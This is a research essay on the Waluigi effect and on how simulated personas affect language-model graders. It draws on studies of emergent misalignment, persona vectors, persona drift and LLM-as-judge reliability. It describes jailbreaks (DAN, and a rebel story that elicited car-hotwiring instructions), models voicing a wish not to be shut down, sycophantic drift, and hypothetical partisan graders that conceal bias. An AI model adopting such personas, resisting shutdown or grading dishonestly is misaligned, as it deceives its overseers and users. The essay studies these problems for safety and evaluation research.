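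$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here P_i(o) is the probability from component i, β_i is that component's weight, and Z makes the results add up to 1. The weights also add up to 1.

Suppose somebody increases the weight of a benevolent component, but the pool's overall output hardly changes. To cancel the increase, either other components that push in the benevolent direction must have lost weight, or components that push against it must have gained weight. If the other benevolent components haven't lost weight, an opposing component must have gained it, and Lee and colleagues call that component Waluigi.

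The theorem requires the output to stay nearly the same. Fine-tuning can meet this condition, because developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. Lee and colleagues mention prompting as one way to increase the benevolent weight, but a prompt may not meet the condition, because a researcher adds the sentence about honesty to change the verdicts. If the verdicts change a lot, the theorem no longer implies that a dishonest component has gained weight.

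Their reason for the condition doesn't apply to yes/no verdicts either. They want to keep every component benefiting from belonging to the pool, but they prove this is impossible when there are only two outcomes, or when the pool averages its components, as the mixture formula does.

Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and do not claim that the components match identifiable personas in a real model. They also prove that, for a small change to the model, bringing out the bad component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the good one alone. Tice and colleagues were not testing this theorem, but they found something similar: including text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining led to fewer bad choices after post-training.

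### Early evidence from chatbots

In early 2023, the main evidence for the Waluigi effect was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users called Sydney. In conversations that users shared, it became rude or rebellious, and Nardo never saw it become polite again. Nardo used this mainly to support the collapse conjecture, the further claim that a long conversation ends in the opposite persona. Users had reason to share the strangest conversations, and commenters suggested that poor fine-tuning could explain the behaviour. The conversations also didn't show how the same model behaved before Microsoft trained it to be polite.

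Nardo also cites tests that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. In these tests, language models' answers expressed a wish not to be shut down, among other worrying preferences, and most of these tendencies grew with model size and with training on human feedback. The result suggests that such training can have unwanted effects, but it is not clear evidence of a Waluigi effect, because expressing a wish to stay switched on is not the opposite of being helpful or honest.

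Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, seem a closer match. A popular one turned ChatGPT into "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a rebel who ignored OpenAI's policies. Nardo wrote another in which rebels free the chatbot from a tyranny. A commenter who tried the same story got ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car, but it refused a later forbidden request.

These cases show that users could reach an opposite character in the chatbots of 2023, but not that training had made it easier to reach. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it would probably have continued a text about hotwiring even without a story about rebels.

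### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have since studied opposite characters under much better controlled conditions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning post-trained models to answer coding requests with insecure code. Some of these models produced fantasies about ruling the world or named Hitler as their ideal dinner guest, according to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025).

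According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented in the prompt as educational. Marks and colleagues point out that the persona selection model can explain why the prompt matters, because someone who adds a flaw on request is only following instructions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave each copy 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training subject. Training on wrong answers in any subject produced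 broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activations into many features. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then tested which of these could cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened.

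The most effective feature was one they called the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed them. The change in its activity also separated all the misaligned copies from all the aligned ones in the main comparison.

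Several of these results fit the argument about bits. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The model still became broadly misaligned, although a reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples. They infer that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called itself another character, such as "AntiGPT" or DAN.

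The change was also easy to reverse. Training a misaligned copy of GPT-4o for 35 steps on secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training it for 35 steps on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. This fits the idea that a character's sign is easy to flip, but it doesn't suggest that flipping to the bad character is easier than flipping back.

One result also illustrates how a character could become easier to elicit before it becomes likely to appear. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, although the copies still gave no misaligned answers in the main test. But bad training data caused this change, whereas the Waluigi effect is about what happens when a model is asked or trained to behave well.

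Emergent misalignment would occur even without a Waluigi effect, since it only requires that bad behaviour in one area makes bad behaviour elsewhere more likely. Wang and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, between the ordinary, safety-trained versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini and versions that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. If safety training made the opposite character easier to bring out, the safety-trained versions should have become misaligned more readily. Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and the versions without safety training were substantially more misaligned after reinforcement learning.

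This is inconclusive evidence against a strong Waluigi effect from safety training. The versions without safety training were still post-trained assistants, and the GPT-4o version already had a misalignment score of 7%, mostly from a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Wang and colleagues also brought out the bad behaviour with further training, so their comparison doesn't measure how well a prompt would have worked.

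The features also suggest that a good assistant has several opposites. Many of the ten strongest were related to sarcasm, satire or fiction. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire led to factual errors. For a judge, the main danger is false verdicts, so the toxic persona may matter less than the sarcasm feature, which brings out a person who says the opposite of what he means.

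A later post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that features of the good character can suppress the bad one. If the same is true of prompts, asking for a good character could make its opposite harder to elicit.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for finding these vectors in post-trained models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to base models.

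The method starts with two opposed descriptions, such as an evil character and a harmless one. The model writes continuations from each, and a second model scores them for coherence and for how strongly they show the intended trait. The researchers discard those with low scores, average the activations over each remaining set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here h̄⁺ is the average for the trait and h̄⁻ is the average for its opposite. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait.

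Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character to the base model in the third person, as in "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", rather than giving it instructions, and had it continue a story about what Alex would do. They used 20 situations and five phrasings, which gave 100 continuations for each persona. They repeated this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model.

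The first usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but the one for humour barely worked by the end. Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the final post-trained model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, Apertus-8B.

So a base model can represent evil and sycophancy well enough for researchers to strengthen them. This isn't evidence that prompting for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out, even though a direction with a trait at one end and its opposite at the other resembles Nardo's picture of a trait with a plus or minus sign. The method guarantees that resemblance, because subtracting one average from another always gives a direction with two ends. It would also give a direction between stories about cats and stories about dogs, even if a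 prompt about cats didn't make text about dogs easier to bring out.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes evidence from Gilg and colleagues (2026) that doesn't depend on this subtraction. They found a direction that tracks how much a model's current character likes a task. It was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email when the model was the default assistant, but strongly active for phishing when the model had an evil persona. The two characters apparently share a representation of preference and differ in what they prefer, which would make it relatively easy to switch from one to the other. *Where is the Mind?* also describes a direction for truth and falsehood that changes with the persona, which makes such a direction less useful for checking a dishonest grader.

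Steering towards a judge can also reduce an opposite trait, sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that adding vectors for critical roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models by an average of 68% and 98% as much as a vector made to control it. The Judge and Skeptic vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions. These results suggest that a judge-like character is less sycophantic on average, but they don't show how easily a further remark would make it sycophantic again.

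### How to test the effect on graders

None of these experiments measures how much additional text it takes to get a dishonest verdict from a base model that has been prompted to be honest. A researcher could measure this with an open-weight base model and a set of answers known to be wrong.

She would label each answer as the work of System A in one prompt and System B in another. Some prompts would open with "You are a grader" and others with "You are an impartial grader who never lies". Half of each kind would also contain a nudge, such as a sentence about the grader's sister working for the company that makes System A. The nudge makes a partisan grader more plausible without asking for a lie.

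The main measurement would be how much more often the model passes an answer when the label is System A. A partisan grader contributes to this gap, but a careless one doesn't, because he passes many wrong answers whatever the label.

The following table uses invented numbers to show what the Waluigi effect would look like. Honest graders pass 10% of the wrong answers and careless graders pass 50%. Partisans pass all of System A's wrong answers and 10% of System B's. The honest opening is equally likely with an honest grader or a partisan, and a tenth as likely with a careless grader. The nudge multiplies the odds that the grader is a partisan by 15.

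| | Neutral opening | Honest opening |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of honest graders | 30% | 77% |
| Weight of careless graders | 68% | 18% |
| Weight of partisans | 2% | 5% |
| System A's wrong answers that pass, without the nudge | 39% | 22% |
| Gap between the labels, without the nudge | 2 points | 5 points |
| Gap between the labels, with the nudge | 21 points | 40 points |

In this example, asking for honesty makes the verdicts more accurate but also makes the partisan easier to bring out. A researcher who measured accuracy only without the nudge would see only the improvement. If the honest opening were also ten times less typical of partisans, the gap with the nudge would be only 7 points, and asking for honesty would have protected the judge.

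A larger gap alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because any description of the grader might make the prompt look more like fiction. The researcher should also test an opening that gives the grader an unrelated virtue, such as "You are a punctual grader who never arrives late". If this increased the gap just as much, the cause would be the presence of a description and not the request for honesty. She should also try many wordings of each opening, since a base model may react to a particular phrase for reasons unrelated to character.

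Other variations could test Nardo's arguments separately. If rules suggest their own violation, "never lies" should produce a larger gap than "reports what the calculation shows", which doesn't mention lying. If the problem comes from plots, the gap should be larger when the evaluation appears in a story than in a table of results. The argument about bits predicts the largest change for elaborate graders who are rare without the prompt, and a smaller one for an ordinary biased reviewer.

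The researcher could then repeat the test on a post-trained version of the same model. One commenter on Nardo's essay proposed a similar comparison in 2023, with predictions registered in advance and blind tests of several base and fine-tuned models. To test Nardo's exact definition, the researcher would also need to train one copy of the base model to grade honestly and another on neutral text of the same length. She could then see which copy the nudge affects more.

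## Whether a simulated grader stays the same over a long evaluation

A base model that gives a thousand verdicts might not apply the same standard to all of them, because each verdict sampled from a prompt could come from a different persona. Small changes to the prompt, such as listing two answers in the opposite order, could also change the persona. If earlier verdicts stay in the prompt, the persona could change as the text grows, which researchers call drift.

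Reading log-probabilities removes the variation between samples, since the same text gives the same probabilities every time, apart from small numerical differences. Putting each answer into a fresh copy of the prompt prevents drift from one verdict to the next. Neither measure removes the effect of wording, because every prompt has some wording and the answers being judged are part of it.

### How often judges contradict themselves

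If three personas together give an answer a 43% chance of passing, two samples from the same prompt will disagree 49% of the time (2 × 0.43 × 0.57). Model judges in recent studies are steadier than that. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency when the same judge repeats a trial at temperature 1.0, the setting that samples tokens with exactly the model's probabilities. Agreement between different judges was lower, at 76%. According to the paper, averaging repeated trials doesn't remove a systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

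A judge's ratings can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated every response three times with the same rubric. LLaMA-3-8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5-7B, with an exact consistency of 97.3% compared with 92.3%, but its ratings agreed less with those of human raters. On mathematics, the correlation with human ratings was 0.026 for LLaMA and 0.506 for Qwen, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

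*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap when a model judge annotated AI-generated stories in five African languages. Over three identical runs, the judge's annotations agreed on an average of 87.5% of categories, and the judge was more consistent than the human annotators were with one another. Yet its annotations of the Hausa stories scored only 0.08 out of 1 for exact matches with the human annotations. Under the mixture formula, high consistency means that one persona dominates or that the likely personas agree, but not that the dominant persona is careful.

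Changing the order of two answers is a harder test than repeating the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares the two tests on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which are collections of paired answers. It measures agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The table shows results for five of its judges.

| Judge | Agreement between repeated runs, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that change with the order, JudgeBench |
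|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.979 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.896 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.892 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.978 | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally consistent on repeated runs of JudgeBench, but changing the order altered more than a third of Qwen's verdicts and only one in fifty of Gemini's. Repeating the prompt alone would not have revealed this difference.

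Rewording the judged answer can also change the labels a judge gives it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave six judges paraphrases and translations of the same responses. Across these versions, the judges' agreement with themselves was only low to moderate on whether the response refused the request, gave a warning or explained itself. The paper also found categories of harm where raw agreement was high but alpha was very low. This can happen when nearly every response gets the same label. A judge that assigned labels at random, calling 95% of responses safe, would still agree with itself about 90% of the time.

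None of these figures is labeled as coming from a base model, and most of the named judges are post-trained assistants. Base and post-trained versions share the names LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so those judges could be either. A base model has no default character, so it may well be less stable than these judges, but that is a guess.

### A contradiction within one reply

A judge can contradict itself within a few sentences, as the post-trained Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it denied and then confirmed that 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues cite Arcuschin and others, who documented similar reversals in several AI assistants.

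The cause could be a bias towards the word "No", a failed portrayal of a single character, or a change of persona between the "No" and the correction. But under the mixture formula, the "No" should have given more weight to characters who think the sum is wrong, and those characters would probably defend their answer.

A researcher could compare the first two explanations by changing how the prompt describes the person who answers. A bias towards one word should remain after the change, but a problem caused by a character who suspects trick questions should become rarer when the prompt describes somebody with no reason to suspect them.

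Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who took a single-token verdict from the first word of the reply would have recorded the opposite of what the rest of it concluded. The episode is also weak evidence that a model doesn't always continue in the same way after one wrong word.

### The collapse conjecture

According to Nardo's collapse conjecture, a model in a long enough conversation eventually switches to the opposite of the prompted persona and doesn't switch back. This is a stronger claim than the Waluigi effect itself, which is only that the opposite persona becomes easier to bring out.

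In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo argues that a model simulating an honest grader will sooner or later produce a dishonest verdict. A dishonest grader can give honest verdicts for as long as it suits him, so they never rule him out. As long as the model gives him some probability, every verdict carries some risk of being dishonest. A single dishonest verdict rules out the honest grader for good, because an honest grader would never give one.

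Nardo connects this asymmetry to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence an observation from one source gives, on average, against another source. Suppose a dishonest grader reveals himself in 5% of his verdicts and otherwise judges exactly as an honest grader would. If he is the one writing the verdicts, the average evidence against the honest grader is infinite, because some of those verdicts are impossible for an honest grader. If the honest grader is writing them, the average evidence against the dishonest one is

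$$\log\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.05$$

per verdict, using natural logarithms. That is very little, but it is more than zero, and it adds up.

### Why clean verdicts count

A commenter on Nardo's essay used this accumulation to object to the conjecture. Each verdict in which the dishonest grader could have revealed himself but didn't makes it slightly less likely that he is there. The risk per verdict therefore keeps falling, and the total risk need not reach 100%.

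Suppose the dishonest grader starts with a weight of 0.1 and the honest one with 0.9. The probability that he has revealed himself after n verdicts is

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.95^n)$$

and if he hasn't, his weight has fallen to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95^n}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.95^n}$$

There is a 9.2% chance that this persona reveals himself within 50 verdicts. However long the evaluation runs, that chance can never exceed 10%, his starting weight. If none of the 50 verdicts exposed him, his weight falls to about 0.85%, and the chance that the next verdict exposes him falls from 0.5% to about 0.04%.

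The evaluation hasn't made the dishonest grader more likely. His weight, averaged over all runs, is still exactly 10%. The text has only revealed which grader the model was imitating, much as if someone had picked one at random at the start and kept him throughout.

Nardo accepted that the objection might be mathematically right, and suggested that the remaining dishonest characters are those who judge honestly until a particular phrase triggers them. Honest verdicts are no evidence against such a grader, so the grader's weight would neither fall nor rise from 10%. Since it wouldn't rise, this reply doesn't restore the conjecture. The reply does describe the partisan, who passes every test unrelated to his aim.

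### Limited memory

Several commenters defended the conjecture by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When old verdicts drop out of the window, the model loses the evidence they provided, and the dishonest grader's weight stops falling.

If the window holds only ten verdicts, his weight after a clean run can't fall below 6.2%, so he has about a 0.3% chance of appearing in each new verdict. Over a thousand verdicts, the chance that he appears at least once is about 96%. If the window holds a hundred verdicts, his minimum weight is about 0.07%. He then has a 9.9% chance of appearing in the first hundred verdicts, and the next thousand add only about 3 percentage points.

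Forgetting can also help the honest grader. A dishonest verdict eventually leaves the context window too, and if the dishonest grader has behaved well since, the model no longer has any evidence against the honest one. The collapse is permanent only if the dishonest grader keeps misbehaving after being exposed. The commenter who worked out this reply assumed he would, since an exposed grader would have no reason to keep pretending.

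Nardo later withdrew the claim that the change is inevitable, noting that a model could instead get stuck in some other state, such as repeating one word forever, which a researcher would at least notice.

### Characters that can turn

The conjecture becomes much stronger if we add the premise that an honest grader can turn dishonest. People change, and so do characters in stories, so a model that predicts text has to give some probability to such a change. The objection depends on each character staying the same, so that a long record of honest verdicts is evidence that the next one will be honest.

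Suppose every grader starts out honest, has a 1% chance of becoming dishonest at each verdict, and never becomes honest again. The probability that a grader is dishonest after n verdicts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 100% as n grows. The table compares this with a grader who was dishonest from the start.

| Verdicts | Fixed dishonest grader has revealed himself | Weight of the fixed dishonest grader if he hasn't | Honest grader has turned |
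|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 9.2% | 0.85% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 0.07% | 63.4% |

The assumption that dishonest graders never become honest again matters as much as the 1% chance of becoming dishonest. If dishonest graders also had a 1% chance per verdict of becoming honest again, the share of dishonest graders would settle at a half, and with a 9% chance it would settle at a tenth. So the conjecture holds only if graders often become dishonest and very rarely become honest again, which doesn't follow from the fact that a liar can imitate an honest person.

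Commenters on Nardo's essay disagreed about how often bad characters become good in fiction. One argued that a character who has visibly gone from good to bad would need an unusual plot to become good again, at least while the model can still see the earlier text. Others named common plots in which villains reform or turn out to have been brainwashed. These arguments are weak evidence about a list of verdicts, which has no plot. But an examiner may still get tired during a long marking job, or become stricter after a run of poor scripts, without intending to deceive anyone.

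Two kinds of evidence would support the premise. The first would come from the training data. Researchers could collect long series of judgements by the same reviewer and count how often the reviewer's standard gets worse and how often it recovers.

The second would come from base models. A researcher could run many long evaluations with the earlier verdicts left in the prompt, and check how often runs with no dishonest verdicts so far produce their first one. If the model is imitating a fixed grader, this rate should fall as the run gets longer, from 0.5% to 0.04% over 50 verdicts in the example. If graders turn dishonest at a constant rate and show it immediately, the rate should stay at 1%. The researcher would have to shuffle the answers so that later ones aren't harder, and continue each run after the first dishonest verdict to see whether the honest grader returns. A falling rate wouldn't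 completely rule out turning, because some graders may be more corruptible than others and turn early.

### Drift in conversations with assistants

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed measurements of drift. They had three post-trained models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses that expressed the role well enough. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the average activation of the model's default Assistant.

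The roles differed most along a direction similar to this axis. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and the default Assistant was near the other. Evaluators, reviewers and examiners tended to be near the Assistant, so a post-trained judge doesn't have to move far from its default character to grade.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to", with 400 continuations at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more characters who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. The characters also described themselves more often as friendly or helpful. This supports the claim that the axis exists before post-training, but the experiment didn't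 measure how far base models drift along it without steering.

Lu and colleagues measured drift in the post-trained models over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They moved away whichever of the three AIs played the user.

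A conversation with Qwen shows how this could affect an evaluation. A user told Qwen about a supposed discovery concerning AI consciousness. Qwen was cautious at first, but as the user kept pushing, it moved steadily away from the Assistant end. It eventually called the user a pioneer, even though the user had mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen behaved like a yes-man, changing its assessment of the theory because the user persisted.

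### Whether the drift is permanent

Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, whereas collapse would make the model's past behaviour decisive. A representation of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far.

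The models could also return to the Assistant persona. In one conversation, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen began far from the Assistant end and gave unethical advice, then returned to its normal range after the user asked for several ordinary explanations. It had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the samples. Nardo had never seen Microsoft's Bing chatbot return to politeness, but this case shows that a post-trained model can make such a return. Post-training may make this possible by giving the model a default character to return to.

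The models stayed near the Assistant when messages asked for limited tasks, technical answers, editing or practical advice. Grading is a limited task, so the request itself shouldn't cause much drift. The text being graded might cause more, because it could be a conversation with a distressed user or an essay in which an AI describes its inner life. Messages that disclosed emotional distress or asked for accounts of experience were among those that moved the models furthest from the Assistant.

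A description of the grader at the top of a long prompt may also lose influence. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that models followed the persona in their system prompt significantly less well after only a few turns. Li and others attributed this to the model's attention to the system prompt decreasing as the conversation grew. If base models behave similarly, "You are an impartial grader" will have less effect by the hundredth answer, and the grader could change for that reason alone.

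Lu and colleagues reduced the effects of drift with activation capping, which raises the activations' component along the axis to a chosen minimum whenever it falls below that level. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a bad persona, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. They did not try it on a base model or a judge.

Capping would keep a grader similar to the Assistant, but not necessarily honest. Lu and colleagues found that the "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. A partisan reviewer and a fair one might likewise have nearly the same position on the axis, and a researcher who monitored only that position would then miss a change from one to the other.

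## Whether naming the judge's role changes the verdicts

Many evaluation prompts begin by giving the judge a role. One example, from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), includes instructions to "act as an impartial judge", ignore the order and length of two responses, and not favour particular names. A shorter version would be "You are a strict, impartial reviewer."

A line naming the judge's role could change the judge's leniency (how good an answer has to be to pass), its accuracy (how often its verdicts are right), or its honesty (whether its verdicts reflect the information the model has). "Strict" describes a less lenient judge, and "impartial" describes an honest one. If a researcher adds the line and fewer answers pass, she has evidence about leniency only.

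### A stricter judge that is no more accurate or honest

The scores in this table are invented. System A wrote answer 4, and other systems wrote the rest. A score above 0.5 is a pass.

| Answer | Correct? | Lenient teacher | Strict reviewer | Partisan of System A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 4 | No | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
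| 5 | No | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 6 | No | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The strict reviewer's log-probability margin is exactly 1 lower than the lenient teacher's on every answer. The reviewer passes two answers and the teacher passes four. Each makes one mistake, the reviewer by failing answer 3 and the teacher by passing answer 4. They rank the answers in the same order, and neither is influenced by who wrote them. They differ only in leniency, so the researcher could get the teacher's verdicts from the strict reviewer by lowering the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.27.

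The partisan passes the same four answers as the lenient teacher, so they have the same pass rate and accuracy. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to present answer 4 as another system's work, which would lower the partisan's score but leave the teacher's at 0.60.

### Six roles for small judges

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested role prompts on five post-trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which acted as judges. They marked answers from two models, one of which (LLaMA-3.1-8B) was also a judge. Each of the two had answered 32,412 questions from eight test sets in mathematics, science and general reasoning, so each judge had about 64,824 answers to mark in each condition. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. It either replied in one word or reasoned at length first.

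The six roles were a strict academic reviewer, a lenient teacher, an industry professional, a logic-focused evaluator, a safety auditor and a judge of helpfulness. A seventh condition, which the paper labels "Base", had no system prompt. Despite the label, none of the judges was a base model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with no role and with the two most clearly opposed roles.

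| Judge | Reply | No role | Strict reviewer | Lenient teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | One word | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoned | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | One word | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoned | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | One word | 89.51 | 89.38 | 89.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoned | 87.93 | 87.75 | 88.01 |
| Phi-4 | One word | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 |
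| Phi-4 | Reasoned | 87.17 | 87.26 | 85.90 |
| Phi-4-mini | One word | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoned | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 |

The two largest drops in accuracy have opposite causes. LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 10.20 points as a lenient teacher because it started to accept wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning, while Phi-4-mini lost 11.91 points as a strict reviewer because it started to reject right answers. Each model shifted in the direction its role suggested, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that direction.

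The strict role may also have conflicted with Phi-4-mini's marking instructions. It was supposed to look only at the final answer, but the role also required it to penalise vagueness and missing steps. A judge that followed the role would fail a correct answer that left out a step.

All six roles raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's one-word verdicts, by between 0.79 and 2.18 points. Because the strict and lenient roles ask for opposite things but both improved accuracy, the gain probably comes from something the roles share, such as the presence of a system prompt. Laddha and colleagues measure a judge's sensitivity by the gap between its best and worst roles, which is 1.39 points for Qwen3-4B. This measure leaves out the gain common to all six roles.

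Qwen3-14B's one-word accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across the six roles. Laddha and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges have a stable internal standard of correctness. That may be right, but accuracy can also stay the same when a judge trades one kind of mistake for the other, as in the strict and lenient columns of the invented table. The task also gives a role little room to affect the verdict, since a capable model only has to compare two final answers.

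Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning can increase a role's influence on the judge, but this does not hold for every model. The gap between roles grew for Phi-4 (from 0.55 to 1.36 points), Phi-4-mini (from 1.06 to 11.74) and Qwen3-14B (from 0.08 to 0.49), but shrank for LLaMA-3.1-8B (from 10.49 to 6.15) and Qwen3-4B (from 1.39 to 0.30).

These results don't test honesty, because the prompt contained the correct answer, so the judge did not have to report its own knowledge, and no role had a stake in the verdict. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) tested roles that do have a stake, such as a defence attorney, and found that they affected how language models summarised legal material. That finding may not apply to verdicts, because a model can slant a summary by leaving things out, while a partisan judge has to call a wrong answer right. The paper also warns that its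 role descriptions were vague. For example, the attorney's client was in "a similar situation", which a model could interpret differently in each case. "Strict reviewer" is also vague, because a reviewer can be strict about evidence, arithmetic or spelling.

### Base checkpoints as judges

Published experiments with base models as judges are hard to find. The most detailed comparison is *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), which followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through post-training. OLMo-2 has a base model and three later checkpoints. The first comes after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, the second after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from ranked pairs of answers, and the last after reinforcement learning. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral-7B and has an SFT and a DPO checkpoint.

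The prompt showed two short stories and ended with "The more creative response is Response". The researchers read the probabilities of A and B as the next token and averaged them over both orders of the stories. In a second version, they replaced "creative" with "better". Before using a judge, they checked whether it could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story across 60 pairs.

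| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr's base (Mistral-7B) | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr DPO | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either word, and every post-trained judge failed with "creative". Most of the failing judges answered "A" regardless of the order. Zephyr's SFT judge chose the scrambled text 87% of the time and gave 99% of its next-token probability to the two letters, so it was confidently answering the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it interpreted "creative" as "unusual". Changing the word helped the two SFT judges, but using each model's usual chat format did not.

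This experiment named a standard, not a role, but its result is a reason for caution about role prompts too. One adjective affected a base model very differently from its post-trained versions. The word "strict" might also affect them differently, so the SLMJury results are a poor guide to what it does in a prompt for a base model.

When the researchers asked which was better, a story written for the prompt or one written for a different prompt, no judge, base or post-trained, picked the right story more than 70% of the time. The base models were less affected by story order. When the question used the word "creative", switching the order changed the OLMo-2 base model's probability by 0.15 on average and the final model's by 0.37. For Zephyr, the change was 0.15 for the base model and 0.21 for the final model. The study covers only two small model families and ten story prompts, and the main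 comparison had no human ratings of creativity.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma-3-12B on a harder task, peer reviews with an accept-or-reject outcome. The instruction-tuned model did better, scoring 0.663 to the base model's 0.559. Post-training makes the model a usable judge and may also add knowledge of the field, so the paper does not attribute the difference to changed preferences. The base model could have known as much about good papers but been worse at giving a verdict.

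The difficulty of getting usable verdicts can also distort a comparison in the base model's favour. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared how well base models and their post-trained versions apply written criteria, but left out the criteria for which the base model's labels were unusable. This is reasonable for comparing judges that produce usable labels, but it removes the cases where the base model did worst.

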